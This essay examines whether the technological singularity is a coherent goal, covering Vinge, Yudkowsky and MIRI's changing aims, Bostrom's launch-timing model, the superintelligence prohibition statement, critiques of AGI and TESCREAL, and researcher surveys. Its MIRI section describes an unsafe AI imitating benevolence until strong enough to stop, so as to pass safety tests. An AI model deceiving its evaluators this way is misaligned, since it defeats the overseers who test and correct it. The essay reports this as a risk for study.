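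People could recognise that they had reached the prediction limit if forecasters suddenly did no better than chance. But the limit is a strange goal, because closing every statistical office and starting a large war would bring it closer by making the future harder to predict. Nobody who looks forward to the singularity would count these as progress, so they must want something else that they expect to arrive with the limit, presumably the superhuman minds.

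### Wanting what nobody can foresee

Vinge's version raises a further problem, because to want something for a reason, you have to believe something about it. If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then paradise, extinction and a world much like ours are all equally consistent with what we know. We would have no reason to prefer that world to this one or to fear it, so someone who thinks the singularity is completely unknowable can't consistently be excited or afraid.

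In *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge considers what we would ask for if we could tailor the singularity to our wishes. People would become their own successors, those who stay as they are would be treated kindly, and lives would last as long as the universe allows. He also fears extinction and, perhaps worse, a world in which minds of roughly human ability do menial work inside much larger ones. These hopes and fears are definite enough to support a goal and a warning, but only because Vinge predicts what happens beyond the point where he says prediction fails.

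He then argues that even the best outcome would be hard to judge. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would seem more like a repeating tape loop than a person, while one that kept growing might eventually have little sympathy for the person it had once been. Someone who wishes to live forever may therefore be wishing for a stranger to exist in the distant future. This is a serious problem for immortality as a goal, but a much smaller one for an extra century of good health.

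Vinge's doubt about whether good and evil would still apply is more far-reaching. If a thief's mind merged with the minds of two honest people, for example, it would be unclear whom a court should punish.

His doubt could mean that the inhabitants of the new era will judge their lives by standards we don't share, or that we can't use our own standards to tell whether their world is good. In the second case, we would have no grounds for wanting that world. A difference in standards is less of an obstacle. A medieval monk might have been appalled by most of a modern city, but he could still have wished for its cure for the plague.

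Vinge seems to believe that our standards would still be of some use. He thinks some notions of ethics would still apply, and mentions a rule he remembers as Good's: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He adds that knowledge, memory and thought, which we already value, need never be lost.

#### Research and children

A goal does not require full foresight. People sensibly pursue research, or have children, without knowing how things will turn out. But they know more about what to expect than Vinge's stronger phrases imply we can know about what follows the singularity.

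A team testing a new drug knows what success would look like, even though it doesn't know whether the drug will work. It can start with low doses in a few volunteers, and it can stop. Prospective parents know less, because they can't choose their child's character. Having a child may also change what they care about, so their present wishes are an imperfect guide. But billions of people have had children and can describe what it is like, whereas nobody has been through a singularity. Parents are also risking mainly their own family's future.

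The reply therefore answers Vinge's mild claim, that a world with superhuman minds would be less knowable, but not the claim that it would be completely unknowable. The reply is also stronger the more AI development resembles a drug trial, because developers can aim at something they don't fully understand if they can test each system on a small scale and withdraw it. A takeoff that lasted a few hundred hours would give them little chance to test or withdraw anything.

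Someone might also want the singularity because they can't foresee its outcome, as readers want a novel to surprise them. That wish is coherent, but unlike the ending of a novel, the outcome of a singularity could kill the person who wanted it.

### The singularitarian programme

Around 2000, a small group made the singularity their goal. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus had coined the word "singularitarian", which at first meant someone who believed that technology would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined it to mean someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He wanted singularitarians to look for opportunities to help and create them where none existed.

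The goal also had to apply to everyone. Someone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave everyone else behind might bring about a singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call that person a singularitarian. Someone who expected the event to exterminate humanity could still be a singularitarian, as long as they were willing to be exterminated too.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) made the goal more concrete by defining success as creating at least one transhuman, a mind beyond the human level, powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe and carry on from there. Volunteers would write an open-source design for AI, and companies would build an industry on it, starting with tools that help programmers find mistakes. The industry would then make it easier to build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, preferably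 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules, would otherwise destroy humanity first. By April 2001 he had labelled much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team might be enough.

The plan missed its dates by a long way, but the goal was reasonably coherent because it had a description, a sequence of steps, and a result people would probably notice. Its weakness was that a mind able to prevent a catastrophe might not want to do so.

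#### Why they wanted it

Yudkowsky pursued the singularity because about 150,000 people died every day and he wanted to end death, poverty and cruelty permanently. He also thought that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence should come first because it could have a conscience.

His third reason, which he called the ultimate one, was that if people are too young as a species to know what they should aim at, they should create a mind that can work it out. He had learned so much in the previous five years that all his earlier views seemed wrong, and he expected that at least one equally deep argument remained undiscovered.

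Yudkowsky's ultimate reason for building a superior mind is that we can't foresee what it would conclude. Patients do something similar when they consult a doctor because they can't diagnose themselves. But they also trust the doctor to try to make them well, and someone with the same medical knowledge could use it to poison them. The argument works only if a more intelligent mind would also have better aims.

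He also thought singularitarians should divide their efforts in much the same way whether they expected an economic boom that ended hunger or the conversion of the planet's mass into tiny computers. That is plausible if both outcomes depend on the same machine. But a person who mainly wants to end hunger could pay for irrigation instead, and a person who expects the planet to be converted has more reason to ask what will happen to its inhabitants.

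Kurzweil's hopes are more medical. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he writes that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. In his 2024 sequel, he expects that by the early 2030s medical progress will add more than a year to the most careful people's life expectancy every year. On his schedule, anyone who wants a long life would start to get it more than a decade before the singularity in 2045.

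#### Chu's complaint

In *What Is the Singularity?*, the economist Chu (2014) wrote that he had not seen a good argument that people should focus their efforts on the singularity. He found it very difficult to "inject value" into the concept, because it describes technology overwhelming people but not what would be good about that.

Chu was right about the bare concept, because the idea that change will become too fast to follow gives nobody a reason to hasten it. He was less fair to people who had given reasons for wanting a singularity. Preventing 150,000 deaths a day is clearly a reason, whether or not a singularity is a good way to do it.

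Chu called a future beyond humanity highly desirable and said that making it happen should be our mission. He also doubted that we would find it incomprehensible, since people could explain nuclear power to hunter-gatherers with a suitable metaphor. His own reason for the mission was that humanity has a transitory role to complete in accordance with the "will" of the universe. That is a much weaker argument than the ones he found inadequate, because it requires the universe to want something and gives us no way to check what it wants.

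### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI's chief executive wrote in a strategy update that its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes the founding mission more mildly, as helping humanity "prepare for the moment" when machines surpass us. Yudkowsky's plan from 2000 supports MIRI's account, which is also more credible because organisations rarely invent embarrassing origins for themselves.

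Yudkowsky later abandoned the assumption about morality. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated the creation of a transhuman mind and its benefit to the world as separate questions. Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality, and the institute changed its focus around 2003. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave "Friendliness" as the objective.

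By the end of the decade, the institute no longer described its work as bringing about an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wanted to make the consequences of such an explosion "good rather than bad". They still hoped AI would help eradicate diseases, reduce nuclear risks and give people more meaningful lives. But they thought an AI with no malice might destroy humanity by using the energy and materials people need to survive.

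Their solution was to give the first such AI good motives that it would keep as it improved itself. Gandhi didn't want to kill people, so he would have refused a pill that made him want to. An AI that cared about people would likewise avoid changing itself into one that didn't. But an AI with bad motives would protect those too, so its developers would have to get the motives right before it became powerful.

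The new goal is better than the old one, though it is harder to tell when it has been achieved. Testers can find out fairly easily whether a machine solves difficult problems. But Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop, so it could pass a test for benevolence.

The organisation has since also reversed its position on restricting technology. In 2000, Yudkowsky opposed attempts to suppress new technologies, partly because he expected rogue states and terrorists to develop them anyway. In 2010, he and his colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, and in 2023 it began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop all AI development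 until researchers know how to align such systems with human values.

MIRI still wants superintelligence eventually, and writes in a footnote to the strategy update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it. This is consistent with wanting to halt development while it is unsafe, but MIRI concedes that regulators may find it difficult to tell when it is safe to proceed.

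Nate Soares of MIRI has suggested that researchers should instead simulate human brains or improve human intelligence, partly because success would be much easier to recognise. This would avoid building a new kind of mind from scratch, but it could still lead to a singularity in Vinge's sense, since enhanced people are one of his four routes to it.

### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry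 and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people have signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine is similar but harder to achieve, because it must far surpass people at every intellectual activity. The prohibition could therefore cover a system that Good wouldn't have called ultraintelligent.

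The signatories disagree about whether superintelligence is a bad goal or a good one that people are pursuing recklessly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio explains what researchers must do to advance towards it safely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal only requires adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense. The wording fits Bengio's and Russell's views better than Harari's, since it gives conditions for lifting the prohibition.

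The actor Stephen Fry rejects the "unknowable and highly risky goal of superintelligence". Taken literally, this has the same problem as Vinge's strict limit, because nobody could know that something completely unknowable was risky. Fry's point makes more sense if the details are unknowable and the danger comes from losing control, because people can object to losing control without knowing what a superintelligence would do.

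Harari thinks controllable AI tools could provide the benefits, and several other signatories say the same about cures for diseases. If they are right, there is much less reason to take the risk. But this is a factual question, and Hardin's announcement gives no evidence about which cures such tools could find and which would need superintelligence.

The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because some of the 95% may have been undecided or wanted only light regulation. The 64% figure is better evidence of public opposition.

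### Bostrom's case for not waiting too long

People who want superintelligence sooner reply that people also die while we wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts current deaths at 170,000 a day and compares humanity to a patient who needs risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in 2000, but Bostrom adds a calculation.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

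(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%, so the 97% figure comes mostly from the assumption about ageing.

In this model, people can only choose between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, they can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table applies his formula to three rates of progress.

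| Risk falls each year by | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The 19% limit is the level of risk at which waiting another year would prevent about as many deaths as it would allow. At that level, another year of research would reduce the chance of killing everyone by about two percentage points. In that year, about 2.5% of people would die of other causes, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. Faster safety research makes waiting more worthwhile at any given level of risk, but it also means the research is finished sooner.

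Bostrom adds many refinements, including people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. The recommended delays are usually a few years or less, unless the initial risk is very high. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a working AGI to study, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

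This advice works only if developers can recognise AGI when they reach it. Bostrom avoids exact definitions of AGI and superintelligence because he says his argument doesn't depend on where the line falls. That is true of the trade-off between risk and delay, but not of the advice to slow down on reaching AGI. If an intelligence explosion carried AI from AGI to superintelligence within weeks, developers might recognise the right moment to slow down only after it had passed.

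#### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, as he states in his subtitle. He leaves future generations for later work, but including them could change the answer completely. He cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made its survival more likely.

Average life expectancy is also a poor measure of what people want. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simplest model. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving less value to extra years in an already long life, and he doesn't treat the simplest model as a guide to policy.

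The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who lose less by waiting. It is less clear who has the right to choose a date for them all. The Statement's requirement of public support is one answer, though a majority could still impose the risk on everyone else.

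In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reckoning, a 58-year-old should be more impatient than average because he has fewer years to lose. But people don't have to accept Bostrom's estimate of the benefits, and they may care more about their children's survival than about their own chance of living for centuries.

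A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's focus on existing people as the correct view, or as his own view, all things considered, but that it might be one component of a better view. The calculation can then show only how strongly one consideration favours an early date, not when anyone should launch superintelligence.

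#### How a ban could go wrong

Bostrom's practical objections to a ban don't depend on the calculation. Development might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. A national security exemption could shift it to the military, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A global enforcement system could become oppressive, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

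All of these are possible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are or compare them with the dangers of having no ban. Some also conflict, since a ban strong enough to keep work from going underground is more likely to become permanent. The objections are therefore most useful for testing particular proposals, for example by checking whether a treaty covers military projects and how it ends. Bostrom prefers a short pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals, because the pause would end when they caught up, though he says the leader is only a few months ahead.

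### Means and ends

Bostrom's argument also shows how wanting superintelligence differs from wanting what it might bring, since he treats superintelligence as a means throughout. He says that if medical researchers found a way, without superintelligence, to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. He could still want it for a better quality of life, but that is another benefit it might bring.

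Whether a means is worth its risk depends on the alternatives. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. A superintelligence's treatments might need trials too, but adding ten years for them to his simplest model lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 96%, so delay alone weakens his case only slightly. His case would be much weaker if less powerful AI could eventually find the same treatments with a far smaller risk to everyone.

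Knowledge is similar. A mathematician who wants a proof might get it from an AI that is good at mathematics and little else. Some mathematicians would rather find proofs themselves, which would be harder if a machine answered every question first, so they may have a reason not to want a superintelligence at all.

A few people seem to want superhuman minds for their own sake. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating "something better" might still be a goal everyone could share. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and found it much less attractive than a future in which people flourish. Chu's hope for humanity's successors is similar, since he doesn't think human happiness should be the final aim.

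These goals are coherent, because people can value the existence of whales or Bach's music apart from any use they make of them. But anyone who would give up humanity for its successors has to be very sure that the successors would be better, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that, as Yudkowsky himself concluded within a few years. Even people with this goal don't particularly need a singularity, because they would have everything they wanted if superhuman minds arrived too gradually for anyone to notice a break in history.

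## Whether AI research assumes a singularity

Few people have openly made the singularity their goal, as Yudkowsky did in 2000. Critics of the AI industry argue more broadly that AI research is heading for a singularity anyway, based on an assumption that researchers rarely state and never defend.

The most persuasive version of the charge that AI research assumes a singularity starts with the leading AI companies, which say they are building AGI but don't agree on what it is. They promise benefits, such as the end of most diseases, that go well beyond what a machine that merely matched people could deliver, so the promises make sense only if AGI soon leads to something far more powerful. On this view, that expectation came from a small movement that was already waiting for a singularity, and people close to the movement helped to found and fund the companies. People who join the field today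 then adopt the goal as they learn the software, without anyone asking for reasons to pursue it.

"Assumes" could mean several things. Researchers might believe that a singularity will happen, or state it as their goal. Their work might make no sense without one. Or the prospect of one might attract the money and talent that keep the work going. Some of these can be true while others are false. In nuclear fusion, for example, a physicist who doubts that fusion will ever power a city might work for a laboratory whose stated goal is commercial fusion. Investors who expect cheap electricity might pay the physicist's salary, while the work produces measurements of hot gases that would be useful even without fusion power.

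### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

The most careful version of the complaint about goals concerns AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) name six "traps" that make it harder to choose worthwhile research goals. They accept that the traps exist without talk of AGI, but think it makes every one of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
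|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People share a word and think they share a goal | Companies and journalists repeat claims about AGI without saying what it is |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts make it unclear what an experiment tested | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | People treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Definitions of "universal intelligence" |
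| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal | OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions | Papers promise generality without defining it |
| Normalized Exclusion | Many communities and disciplines have no say | Only a few companies can afford the computing power |

A survey of AI researchers provides some independent evidence for the Illusion of Consensus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. 44% answered "Not much", although the forecasts were spread over many decades. The question was about dates, but researchers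 who misjudge their agreement on dates could easily do the same with definitions.

The complaint that definitions of intelligence are not value-neutral applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simple environments the most weight. Legg and Hutter give a reason for the weights, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would reply that "intelligence" is like "health" because any definition includes a view about which abilities are worth having. This is plainer in OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which excludes looking after an elderly parent at home because nobody pays for it. According to press reports from December 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used an even narrower definition, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

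Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking a shortcut now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean, including handling many kinds of task, handling data unlike anything in training, and surprising people. A system that meets one of these standards may fail another. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a product meant to work everywhere has no specific set of conditions to test.

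Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, that the field pursue many goals by many methods and share computing power more evenly among them, and that more people help set the goals, including users, experts in other disciplines and the workers who label training data. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is even vaguer than AGI, though they point out that established methods exist for checking whether a tool meets its users' needs.

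One reply is that AGI needs a better definition rather than a replacement. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation in cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now so hyped that a careful definition won't fix it.

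One of their examples makes the remedy look less straightforward. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while industry funded expert systems, programs that follow rules written by hand. This supports their call for many approaches, but someone who had asked for a specific, well-supported goal in the early 1980s would probably have funded expert systems too. General systems have also been more successful than a reader of the 2025 paper might have expected. The models that write most of Anthropic's code are closely related to the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That success doesn't answer the complaint about who chooses the goals, which would apply however well the systems worked.

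### From AGI to the singularity

An argument against AGI as a goal is not necessarily an argument about the singularity, because engineers can pursue AGI without believing in an intelligence explosion. A company could build a machine that matches people at most tasks, rent it out, and expect it only to lower wage bills. Its engineers might think that Thorstad was right about diminishing returns.

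Some of the traps identified for AGI also apply to the singularity. The Illusion of Consensus is worse for the singularity, because its definitions don't all describe a capable machine, as definitions of AGI do. Vague concepts harm experiments in the same way in both cases. Generality Debt takes an extreme form in Yudkowsky's early hope that a superior mind would work out what humanity should aim at, which would postpone every decision about goals until after the machine existed.

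The rest of the charge applies to someone who wants AGI because they expect it to turn into a superintelligence and solve everything else, but not to someone who wants it for cheaper office work. The first person's plan includes the singularity, or something very like it.

### Gebru and Torres on where the goal came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the second reason is the real one. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday* traces the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (enhancing people with technology), extropianism and cosmism (creating new kinds of minds and settling space), singularitarianism, rationalism (a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great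 weight to the distant future).

In *TESCREAL*, a later summary, Torres describes how the goal follows from the philosophy. The philosophy holds that advanced technology will create "posthumans" who spread through the universe, and that once AGI becomes superintelligent, people can have it design paradise. On this view, utopia is probably out of reach without AGI, so humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. Torres says the movement began in the early 1990s and became highly influential in Silicon Valley around 2015.

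Gebru and Torres also criticise the movement on moral grounds. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, traces the movement's values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this account, racist and ableist attitudes survive in the effort to build AGI, and that effort harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while its leaders talk about safety and benefiting humanity.

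The argument as Torres summarises it explicitly assumes a singularity, because AGI has to become superintelligent before it can design paradise. If people build AGI for this reason, the charge applies fully to their work, but it is hard to show that they do. Globaia, an environmental group, notes in its guide to the paper that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. An ideology could start that race even if the researchers in it had never heard of the ideology. But those researchers wouldn't be assuming a singularity themselves, so the case would have to rest on the beliefs of founders and funders.

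There is good evidence for some of Gebru and Torres's claims. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 summit. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly joking, since Yudkowsky by then wanted the work stopped, but the statement fits what Gebru and Torres claim.

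Torres's account fits the earlier history less well, because researchers were already trying to build machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, a generation before the movement Torres describes. That movement may still explain why rich people funded AGI after 2010.

### Guilt by association

One of two widely circulated replies to Gebru and Torres is *Against TESCREALISM*, which the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog wrote in answer to a thread by Torres, before the full paper appeared. The blogger compares the TESCREAL label to an imaginary ideology called "Demotism", which includes both democracy and fascism because both claim to rule in the name of the people. Anyone could then discredit democracy by pointing to what fascists did. The blogger also objects to the link with eugenics. In the blogger's account, Torres treats later movements as tainted because they borrowed from transhumanists,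 and someone who used the word "transhumanism" early on favoured eugenics.

This is a fair reply to the moral criticism. Where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no interest in posthumans. But the reply doesn't answer the historical claim, because how researchers came by a goal is relevant evidence of whether they examined it. If a hospital gives a treatment because its founder heard about it at a church meeting, the treatment may still work, but somebody should check whether the hospital ever tested it.

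In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to leave their bodies or settle other galaxies. Brennan also thinks that Torres's disagreement with longtermists is mostly about facts, since anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

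Even so, Brennan finds the label useful for grouping people who disagree about AI but share several premises. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Both believe that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI is among the most important technologies in shaping that future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted.

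That is probably the best defence of the charge, and it comes from a critic of the people who made the charge. People who argue only about whether a singularity will be good or bad can easily stop asking whether it will happen. But this defence describes the premises of a debate in one part of California, and AI research is much bigger than that debate.

### What researchers expect

In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. The panel's interim report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". Some members wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion. The organisers picked the panel, so its views may not have been typical, but these senior figures weren't assuming a singularity at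 the time.

Larger surveys since then have found researchers divided. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching the human level. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 1% to 25%. The median estimate for an explosive improvement in the world's technology within the same two years was 20%, with the middle half between 5% and 50%.

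Researchers' answers change a great deal when the question allows more than two years. In the 2022 round, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching the human level, and an 80% chance that technological progress would have sped up dramatically by then. Most of these researchers therefore doubted a sudden takeoff but thought a slow one likely. Whether they believed in "the singularity" depends on whether a thirty-year transition counts as one, as it would for Chalmers, whose timescales run to decades.

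The surveys also asked researchers how likely they found an argument for the intelligence explosion "to be broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". In the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues describe, about three in ten respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, about a quarter gave it roughly even odds, and nearly half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 2016 answers were much the same.

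Researchers who are this evenly split aren't taking the conclusion for granted. The question is also easier to agree with than Good's argument, because it is only about faster progress, and respondents had to imagine that AI was already doing nearly all research. Someone who saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, as in the combined 2023 forecast, and a 10% chance that it would vastly surpass humans two years later would give such a fast takeoff only about a 5% chance of happening by 2049.

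Grace and colleagues found that small changes in wording had large effects on forecasts. They asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two questions sound nearly identical, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled belief about the future and had not thought much about the question.

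The respondents also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. They expected it to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved three years after the survey. The surveys are therefore much better evidence of what researchers assumed in 2023 than of what AI will do, and some respondents have presumably changed their minds.

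#### Inside the companies

Averages over thousands of researchers could hide a group that assumes a singularity. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked for such differences in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

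Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally from automating AI research. One researcher at a leading company defended the word "singularity", arguing that no one could see what would follow once something was improving itself so quickly. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of computing power.

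Researchers at the companies and the universities differed sharply. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss what would follow. Academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student didn't think most AI researchers even considered the problem. Another said that someone who raised it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

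Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". The 25 who accepted had probably thought about the subject more than the other 157. Because the sample wasn't random, the result that 23 of the 25 didn't dismiss the idea doesn't show what the whole field thinks. The contrast between companies and universities is more believable because the researchers recruited both groups the same way, but it is based on very few people.

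Opinion seems to have moved further in 2026. The blog Noahpinion introduced a sceptical guest essay, Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, by describing a "widespread belief" among researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists that self-improving AI will take off and create a singularity. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now expect superintelligence as soon as 2027. Neither source is a survey, and a widespread belief may not be the usual one. But the claim that researchers expect a singularity is much more likely to be true of AI companies in 2026 than it was of the profession in 2009.

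### What researchers say they are aiming at

Researchers can believe a singularity is coming without aiming for it. The best historical evidence that AI research aimed for one from the start is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon first used the name "artificial intelligence". They list self-improvement fifth among seven topics. They write that a truly intelligent machine will probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement", that people have suggested some ways of doing this, and that the question deserves further study.

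Self-improvement has been on the field's agenda since the field was named, ten years before Good's paper. But the three-sentence passage does not mention runaway improvement, and a program that gets better at draughts by playing against itself would fit its description. The four proposers treated self-improvement as a probable feature of intelligence and asked for money to study it, which is nearly the opposite of assuming it.

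Published research shows even less sign of the target. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied which values machine-learning papers promote, in work included in the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). They took 100 of the most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and coded more than 3,500 sentences by the values they expressed. Two people separately coded 40 of the papers, and their agreement scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent for a judgement of this kind.

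The most common value was performance. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that 87% of the papers promoted it, a figure from an early version of the study; the figure in the published version is 96%. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also very common. Only 15% of the papers connected their work to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harms.

These papers mostly aim to beat the previous result, and a researcher can try to make a program label photographs 2% more accurately without having any view about humanity's future. That counts against the idea that the field's stated goal is a singularity. However, 85% of the field's most influential papers gave no social reason for the work, which also makes it hard to argue that the field has considered its goals carefully.

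The method would miss any hopes that researchers kept out of their papers. *Automating Ambiguity* points out that researchers write papers to win reviewers' approval, and for most of this period, mentioning superintelligence would have done little to win it. The sample also ends in 2019, before most of today's leading systems existed.

A second AAAI panel, which reported in 2025, asked about goals directly in a survey that drew 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Some 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. Most (76%) thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

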